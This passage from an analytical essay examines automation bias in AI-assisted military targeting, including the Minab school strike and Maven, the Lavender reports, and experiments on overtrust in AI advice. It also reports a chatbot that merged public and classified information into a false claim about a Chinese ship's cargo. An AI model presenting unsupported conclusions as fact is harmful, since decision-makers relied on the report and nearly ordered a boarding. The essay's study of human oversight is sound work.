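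She also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more information, nobody supervising it can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An ammunition depot on a list of military targets would look acceptable, so the operator could approve it without knowing whether the computer had followed its rules.

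Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is confusing here because an officer who must approve every missile launch is "in the loop", but she can still be out of the loop in the psychologists' sense.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995. People chose routes for a car journey, some alone and others with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Then the system failed and everyone had to choose without it. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide. They had perceived as much as the others but understood less of it, and this loss of understanding was smaller among people who had kept more of the decision for themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively watching.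 Choosing a route is much simpler than choosing a target, but the same pattern would be worrying in a targeting office, where staff might be able to list everything on the screen without having considered what it means together.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but worsened awareness and left people less able to cope when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. Maven analyses information when it draws a yellow box around a vehicle, and selects actions when it ranks the aircraft that could bomb it.

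Skilled professionals may do better. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and reported in 2020 that they had not found it. But those operators knew their plant thoroughly. A soldier who has taken the Army's planned eight-hour course on Maven won't know the system, or the towns on its map, nearly as well.

Evidence about modern AI is thinner. Endsley's *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that systems that learn make Bainbridge's problem worse, because people find it harder to understand how they work and where they fail, but it does not test this in an experiment. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors at Polish endoscopy clinics who had started to use software that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the software, the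 share of patients in whom the doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before it arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. But the doctors' task resembles that of an analyst who is used to yellow boxes and must examine a video without them.

This suggests that an army should test operators' awareness in cases where the system is wrong, since average performance can improve while people get worse at noticing its mistakes. It doesn't show that operators would be better informed without software, since somebody who has to read 179 data sources unaided will also miss a great deal.

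### How much checking fits into a day

If a team spends 30 minutes checking each of the 1,000 targets from the first day of the war with Iran, the whole list takes 500 team-hours. To finish within 24 hours, 21 teams would have to be working at all times, which means 63 teams in eight-hour shifts. With four people in a team, the Army would need about 250 people. It could find them, but that is about twelve times as many people as in the 20-person targeting cell from the Army's exercises.

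Even 21 teams would have very little slack. They could do 1,008 half-hour checks in a day, eight more than they need. A single building that needed four more hours of enquiry, because someone had to find an old colleague or wait for a drone, would use up all eight. The average time per check therefore matters less than how the army divides the time among targets, since a tank column in open desert may need no more than five minutes and a building in a town may need more than three hours.

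Staff can also prepare targets beforehand. Seven teams could do 500 team-hours of work in ten working days. An army can best prepare this way for the first day of a planned war, because it has often known about the enemy's bases for years. The average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days in Iran would require eight teams working round the clock, and staff had less time to study any targets that emerged during the fighting.

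A prepared file can go out of date, and a ten-year-old file doesn't show that anyone has thought about the target recently, so someone has to look again shortly before the attack. If comparing a new image with the file took two minutes, a thousand comparisons would take 33 hours, which two teams could manage in a day. An average of 86 seconds per target therefore doesn't show how long anyone thought about each one.

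Software reduces the hours needed, but the effect on an army depends on which work it replaces. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. If those 50 people worked eight hours a day, five days a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours to four. An army loses little if those people spent the time copying coordinates between systems, but much more if some of them were examining images.

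### Twenty seconds for Lavender's recommendations

The best-known dispute over how long operators spend checking an AI system's output concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

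The Israeli army denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people it could attack, and said that it used no AI system to identify militants. It added that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that officers had only seconds.

In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that soldiers originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human analysis to confirm one of Lavender's predictions. According to the newspaper, the requirement fell to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. Like the earlier accounts, the article relied heavily on unnamed sources.

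The army's rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because a unit can shorten an examination that the rules require. Other staff may also have studied a person before the last officer spent 20 seconds on him. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. But what an officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. An officer who only confirms that a target is a man will notice when the system has selected a woman by mistake, but never when it has selected a man by mistake. Without records of what each reviewer opened and for how long, outsiders can't tell how often officers checked only the target's sex.

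### What outsiders can establish about Minab

There is more public evidence about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Saturday is a school day in Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 168.

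The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. The school operated openly, and commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

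Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the Minab school strike or during the rescue. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty's finding that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the adjacent base. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and someone had probably put the school on a target list.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. But according to Human Rights Watch (2026), the *New York Times* reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

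### What anonymous officials say about the inquiry

The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and has kept its report secret. Most of the public information about the report comes from a September investigation by Bloomberg News, published in the Los Angeles Times. The officials who described the inquiry asked Bloomberg not to name them. Hindustan Times and other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, so their reports don't confirm it.

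According to these officials, the main military intelligence database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database staff use to choose targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that other people looked at the building in later years and also left the main database unchanged.

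In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise the list. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, people took hours to prepare such lists. The officials said much of the work now took several minutes.

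Some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often form their own understanding of what the tools do. If so, the staff had an inaccurate picture of the software as well as of the school. If a person believes that the system checks the age of every entry, it seems to her that she has good reason not to check it herself.

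A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Sankar told CBS News that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and human error was the likely cause, although he also advised people to wait for the final report. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying blame. The officials may also have an interest in blaming software and staff cuts, since this makes the people who checked the target look less bad. Much of both accounts can be true, since Maven may have worked exactly as specified while its users relied on it for something it didn't do.

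### The missing civilian-harm reviewers

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm. They map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, estimate who will be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that several teams lost about 90 percent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

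The officials said nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were never mandatory, although they had become routine. At half an hour per target, the former team of ten could have reviewed all 1,000 first-day targets in 50 hours each, or a little over a week, while one person would have needed twelve and a half weeks.

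The officials don't know whether a review would have saved the school. A reviewer who relied on the same database would have read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. But someone assigned to look for civilians near a naval base is more likely to open a recent image and wonder about the football pitch than someone assigned to complete a list of naval targets.

### The UN mission's finding

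In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, another Iranian town.

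In *UN Report*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) writes that the mission found the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that it was hit accidentally during the attack on the base. A crew can deliberately aim at a building while believing it is a barracks, so this finding does not necessarily mean that Americans knowingly attacked schoolchildren. The passages about verification fit a mistaken belief better, since there would be little point in faulting someone for not checking a fact they already knew.

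"Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains it as a credible basis for the allegation that warrants further investigation. The UN report isn't binding. It also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in suppressing protests. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the strike could not be dismissed as a blameless mistake, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Neither that argument nor the UN finding on verification depends on what Maven did.

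### What has changed since the strike

Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well they work without knowing how many anomalies they missed. They would also have needed access to the system that held the analyst's 2019 note, or to a recent image. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) notes that by November the company was publicly stressing civilian protection.

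Central Command has announced less specific changes. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress the command was working to protect civilians better, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objected in July that the Pentagon had no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

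The Pentagon's report apparently remains unpublished, though officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said that the investigation was still under way. On 17 November, two weeks after the vote, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still assessed the strike's legality from the available evidence.

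A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Under the House version, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by maintaining that the work is unfinished, and it wouldn't have to make the report public.

### Whether AI caused the error

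The evidence so far doesn't show that AI caused the strike on the school. The classification was wrong years before anyone entered it into Maven, and nobody has produced evidence that the software malfunctioned or chose the target on its own. AI could still have contributed by helping staff produce a very long target list quickly, or by making people feel that someone had already checked it. To find out, investigators would have to work out what the same staff would have done without AI.

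The fact that the target passed through Maven doesn't settle this, because Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, including the good ones. Comparisons over time are not much better evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. This counts against claims that AI makes strikes safer, but other things may have changed at the same time.

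Militaries have also made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his agency had used a flawed method to locate its intended target, a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases staff used to check the target didn't have the embassy's correct location, and no reviewer caught either mistake.

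### How Minab bears on the three views

Koch and Devitt would say that whoever approved the strike needed to understand both the building and the limits of the software. The Minab case especially supports the second point, if the anonymous account is right. But the most useful information, the analyst's note, was in a system cut off from the targeting database, so even a more conscientious officer might never have found it. She could have found the football pitch by asking for a recent image, so there is still some case that she should have known, depending on whose job it was to ask and how long they had.

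The missiles were accurate, but they were aimed at the wrong building. People who prefer rules and testing can argue that a simple rule would have prevented the strike by requiring someone to compare a recent image of the building with its description before any attack. A rule that only set a date for the last review might have let the target through, if staff looked at the site in later years without correcting the entry. An exercise with a few outdated entries could also have taught Central Command's staff, before the war, that Maven would not warn them about such errors. But the case also gives reason to doubt that an army in a hurry will write such rules and run such tests.

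Critics of human approval see the school as an example of what they fear, since American procedure traditionally puts analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders between a database entry and a launch. Belgrade suggests that such a chain can also fail at a slower pace, so speed may not fully explain the failure. The critics have a stronger case when they focus on the leaders who set the timetable and cut the staff. An officer at Central Command could have asked for a new image of one building, but she could not have brought back nine colleagues or postponed the war by a week.

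## Can training and design reduce automation bias?

Before the strike on the school in Minab, some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. An army could try to prevent this misplaced trust by teaching operators what the software doesn't do, or by designing it so that they have to check the intelligence themselves. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies, mostly in short exercises with civilians.

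In most of the experiments, people answer a question, receive advice that is sometimes wrong and may then change their answer. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count how often people abandon a correct answer after bad advice, which is a sign of automation bias. They can also count how often people keep a wrong answer despite good advice, which is a sign of algorithm aversion.

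### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used identifying features to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with some features hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, a "team member" gave advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

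Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to see both its uses and its limits. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They gave each participant a score based on a short quiz, how much the participant had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. The results fitted the prediction. After advice from an algorithm, the estimated chance that a participant changed their answer was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent in between, and fell to 16 percent at the highest.

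Someone who drops a wrong answer on good advice has used the advice well, so whether people changed their answers matters less than whether the changes were improvements. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their knowledge of AI increased. This suggests that more knowledgeable people were better at telling good advice from bad, and didn't simply ignore more of it.

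The estimate for the most knowledgeable participants is the least certain because there were few of them. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 got full marks on the two quiz questions.

Horowitz and Kahn also didn't train anyone. They compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and who probably differed in other ways. Their curve therefore can't predict how the Army's planned eight-hour Maven course will affect soldiers, but it raises the possibility that a short course could make them trust AI more without teaching them when to doubt it. The Army could find out by testing soldiers before and after the course on a mix of right and wrong recommendations.

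Skill at the task may matter as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. This may be partly because skilled people have fewer wrong answers to change. But an analyst who is good at recognising school buses can also check the model's label against her own judgement, however much or little she knows about machine learning.

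### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, and only cases where the advice came from an algorithm.

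The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 out of 516) and the civilians in 9.0 percent (143 out of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians.

Their paper also gives a second, higher pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The pairs are compatible because they are shares of different totals. The lower figures appear to be shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have led anyone into a mistake. The higher figures come from a regression, a statistical model, that uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong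 advice, their 20 errors would be 7.8 percent of 258, which is close to the regression's estimate. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software makes a mistake.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, many of these cadets identified the aircraft correctly at the start, received advice that matched and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 rounds as ones in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but 516 is roughly the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. They also acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the software. These figures are therefore weak evidence that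 people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice, or that West Point has failed to reduce algorithm aversion.

The gap in automation bias is better evidence, but it doesn't show that training caused the gap. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the civilians on knowledge of it. But in the regression, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The academy may select careful people, or cadets may take a military exercise more seriously. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill or effort.

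The two groups also answered three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and people's reactions to the words "AI algorithm" may have changed since then. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail doesn't depend on technology, which is true but doesn't address those reactions. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

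Even if the training worked, identifying an aircraft with a guide to its wings is much simpler than recognising that a building's use has changed. The participants were cadets, not experienced targeting officers with hundreds of recommendations to review. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, such as missing a school bus that the software had failed to flag, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

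Training may be able to build on the cadets' apparent sensitivity to how well an adviser has been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. For the civilians the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' difference as a sign of calibrated trust. But the researchers set the correctness of the advice at random, so cadets who trusted the "tested" adviser more were relying on its description rather than on a better record. This habit would help an army that gives its officers honest test results, but it would also lead officers to trust an adviser too much if the army exaggerated those results.

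### Advice that nobody can check

People followed AI advice far more often in an experiment that gave them no way to check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran 12 such rounds and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

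In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds was 53.8 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their identification in 67.3 percent of these cases. Accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing, because their first answers were usually right and they usually changed them. In both experiments, participants also reversed their decision about whether to fire in more than 60 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed.

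Changing how the robot looked made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text. Making a system less humanlike is therefore unlikely to eliminate automation bias.

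The robot's agreement also had an effect, raising the confidence of participants who kept their answer by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random. An officer who already thinks a building is a depot could likewise become more confident after a second system agrees, even if that system has added no evidence.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, given the robot's real accuracy. But the participants had no good way to discover that accuracy, because they never learned whether an answer had been right. If two observers are each right 72 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about 40 percent of cases, or about five rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed with participants in about six, a difference few people would notice. Still, the robot had told them that it could be wrong, and they had no good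 reason to assume it was more accurate than they were.

Participants resisted more when they had first seen civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice. They were also less likely to change a correct answer. The researchers stress that the task doesn't resemble real military identification, and they didn't recruit soldiers. Their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from West Point, but the contrast supports designing the screen to show the morning's image next to the word "truck", so that the analyst can check the label herself instead of deciding whether to trust it.

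### When checking is possible but people don't do it

An operator may still accept a wrong answer from an AI system when she could have worked out the right one herself. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where a person hands over one sum but stays in charge of the reasoning.

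Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used the chatbot were also more confident, even after errors.

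According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants accepted incorrect answers 80 percent of the time. The 15-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway.

The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. This is a problem for armies because an officer in a hurry benefits most from correct software but has the least chance to notice when it is wrong. Similarly, in the aircraft study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had less time or more hidden features.

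In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This may have reduced surrender somewhat but didn't eliminate it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later study in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People answered 27 percent correctly without AI and 9 percent with it, or 16 percent with it when the researchers paid for accuracy. The AI also reduced the share of people who said they didn't know from 44 percent to 3 percent, and payment raised it only to 8 percent.

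These results suggest that telling an officer how much is at stake won't be enough, even though she has stronger reasons to be careful than a participant who may earn a small bonus. The drop in "don't know" answers is especially worrying for targeting, where "I don't know who uses this building" may be the most useful thing an analyst can say. Software could offer a "don't know" button beside "confirm" and "reject", and commanders could make sure that nobody suffers for pressing it.

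People may be warier when software advises on morality. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers for ethical military decisions, reports that participants often doubted a robot's moral authority, and none described following it blindly. These are participants' own accounts of their reasons, which may leave out influences they didn't notice. Someone sceptical of machine morality could also still approve the strike on the school, because she would take the mistaken label "depot" as a fact, not as moral advice.

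### Explanations and forced checks

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that software explanations meant to reduce automation bias can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or demand too much effort, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, the explanation that a vehicle was labelled a truck because it is long and has large wheels sounds reasonable but fits a bus equally well. The same research found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For the vehicle at the depot, a useful screen would show the features that distinguish a truck from a bus and prompt the analyst to identify which of them she can see.

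Designers can also slow people down on purpose. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on decisions made with generative AI, describes several ways to do this, such as requiring users to decide before they see the AI's advice, delaying the advice, or giving it only on request. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which these measures reduced overtrust. Participants were planning healthy meals, so the effect may not be as large in a targeting office.

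Deciding before seeing the software's advice has its own drawback. *Thinking Twice* explains that when people notice a conflict between answers, they may step back from their first intuition or look for reasons to keep it. An officer who has written down "depot" before the software flags a school bus might defend her answer instead of changing it. A measure against automation bias could therefore increase algorithm aversion, so an army would need to test it with good advice as well as bad.

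A targeting analyst can't form an independent view of a building if the file already labels it a depot. In a useful check, the analyst would see neither the database entry nor the model's label, and would answer "What is this building?" instead of "Is this building a depot?" At five extra minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours. An army could limit the check to targets in towns and a random sample of the rest.

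The people who do these blind checks should probably not spend all day with the same model. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI system that was systematically wrong about some of them. In one experiment, participants kept making the system's mistakes after the researchers removed it, and didn't improve over the following trials. The bias also spread to ambiguous images. An analyst who has seen a model call hundreds of buses "trucks" might start to do the same, and switching off the labels would then not give the army an independent opinion.

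### Fewer errors from worse reviewers

Better software can reduce the number of mistakes that get through even if it makes people worse at catching them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 percent are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the 50 errors let 10 through. In a new version, only 1 percent are wrong, but the reviewers have grown complacent because they so rarely find anything. They catch only 30 percent of the 10 errors and let seven through. The table also shows what would happen if they had stayed alert, or if the new system's error rate rose to 5 percent in a new place.

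| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, alert reviewers | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| New system, complacent reviewers | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| New system, alert reviewers | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| New system in unfamiliar conditions, complacent reviewers | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |

In a hypothetical case, human reviewers stop 40 of the 50 mistakes made by an army's targeting software. After the army adopts a more accurate system, they stop only three of 10. The number of missed mistakes falls from 10 to seven, so an army that kept the old system just to keep its reviewers alert would make more wrongful strikes. But human review has nearly stopped working, and the army may not notice while the software performs well, because fewer mistakes get through than before. The literature review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that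 very accurate software does encourage such complacency.

In the last row, the army moves from the desert to a town where the model confuses buses with trucks, and 35 errors get through, more than three times as many as with the old system. The reviewers catch 15 errors instead of three, so someone tracking their rejections might notice the change. But if the reviewers also reject 2 percent of the correct recommendations, total rejections rise only from about 23 to 34, which is easier to dismiss as an unusual week.

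An army should not judge reviewers only by the errors they catch, either. Someone who rejected 80 percent of the old system's recommendations at random would catch about 40 of the 50 errors, but would also reject 760 of the 950 correct recommendations. To measure both kinds of mistake, trainers need recommendations whose right answers they know. With only 10 real errors in 1,000 recommendations, it would take them a long time to learn how good a reviewer is. Planted errors, like the images of weapons that airports insert into the X-rays of ordinary bags, would give results sooner and give reviewers something to find. Trainers should plant them only in exercises, because in a live targeting system a school planted as a false target could be attacked if every check missed it.

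### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the 2026 war with Iran, several people missed an error involving AI before anyone caught it. CNN reported in September that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

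The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft were already in the air. The operation stopped only when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

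CNN relied on four unnamed people and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to its questions, and Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The public doesn't know who ordered the closer look or why.

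If the account is right, the analyst relied on a conclusion that checking the evidence could have disproved, which resembles an error of commission. The report looked like any other intelligence report, and its readers may not have known that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Training against automation bias can't help readers who don't know that they are dealing with automation. Even careful readers could have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

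A better design would link every AI-generated claim to the intercept or document behind it, mark the claim as AI-generated, and keep that link when software rewrites the text. The military could also require someone other than the analyst to open those sources before anyone acts on the report. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Under that arrangement, officials can still catch a false report, but possibly only after the aircraft have taken off.

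## Can software support moral and legal judgement without replacing it?

Officials opened the intercepts behind the report on the Chinese ship and found that its claim about the cargo was false. But an attack based entirely on true claims can still be unlawful or wrong. Some engineers also want software to help officers judge whether an attack is lawful and right, for example by warning them that an option breaks a rule or showing them whom it would probably kill.

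### The Future Combat Air System demonstrator

Koch holds that machines can assist responsible people but never bear responsibility themselves. Koch has proposed a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the European project to link crewed jets with drones. In Koch's scenario, a drone flies ahead of a crewed jet to find vehicles that support enemy air defences. A soldier playing the drone's sensor operator has to identify the vehicles both with and without AI.

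The demonstrator is meant to show the limits of its situation picture. The software marks each vehicle and gives its type and a level of certainty. The soldier can open a dialogue that enlarges the image, highlights the features the model recognised, and shows which sensor was decisive in classifying the vehicle as "hostile". At the depot, such a dialogue might show an officer that the camera image was ambiguous and that the label was based mainly on the old database entry.

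Koch also wants the system to look for faults in its own data, such as "data incest", in which one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several independent pieces. For example, three reports that call the building a depot may all have copied the same old entry. He doubts that engineers can ever make such systems fully explainable, and aims for a "grey box" that a soldier can partly see into. But the dialogue is optional, and an officer who already trusts the label has the least reason to open it.

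A second function checks the soldier's options against the law and the rules of engagement, and warns her if she chooses one that breaks them. A third forecasts the probable consequences of each option and how uncertain they are. In the depot example, a useful forecast would estimate deaths both if the building is a depot and if it is a school. Finally, before a mission, soldiers would face ethical dilemmas in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the system and its surroundings. Koch regards soldierly virtues as habits that people acquire through training.

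According to Koch, by July 2024 the project had examined only how soldiers observe a situation and orient themselves in it. The legality check and the forecast, its most ambitious functions, mainly concern the later steps of deciding and acting, so they were probably the least developed. Koch reports no tests with soldiers in either his 2022 design or his 2024 account. No later results appear to be public, so the demonstrator's status in 2026 is unclear. The wider programme was in difficulty by 2025, when Dassault and Airbus were openly disputing who should lead work on the crewed fighter.

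Koch's thesis that drones built this way could put noncombatants at considerably less risk than other weapons is therefore a prediction. His planned comparison of soldiers with and without AI could test part of it.

### Rules a computer can check

Suppose a school stands 90 metres from a target, and a bomb could injure people up to 120 metres away. Software can draw a circle around the target, find that the school lies inside it and warn the officer. The calculation is simple, engineers can test it on thousands of invented maps, and it works equally well at any hour. Maven already displays some of the data this check needs. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, Maven's screens can show locations on the no-strike list, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones.

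Like Arkin's ethical governor, the check can't protect a school that the database calls a depot.

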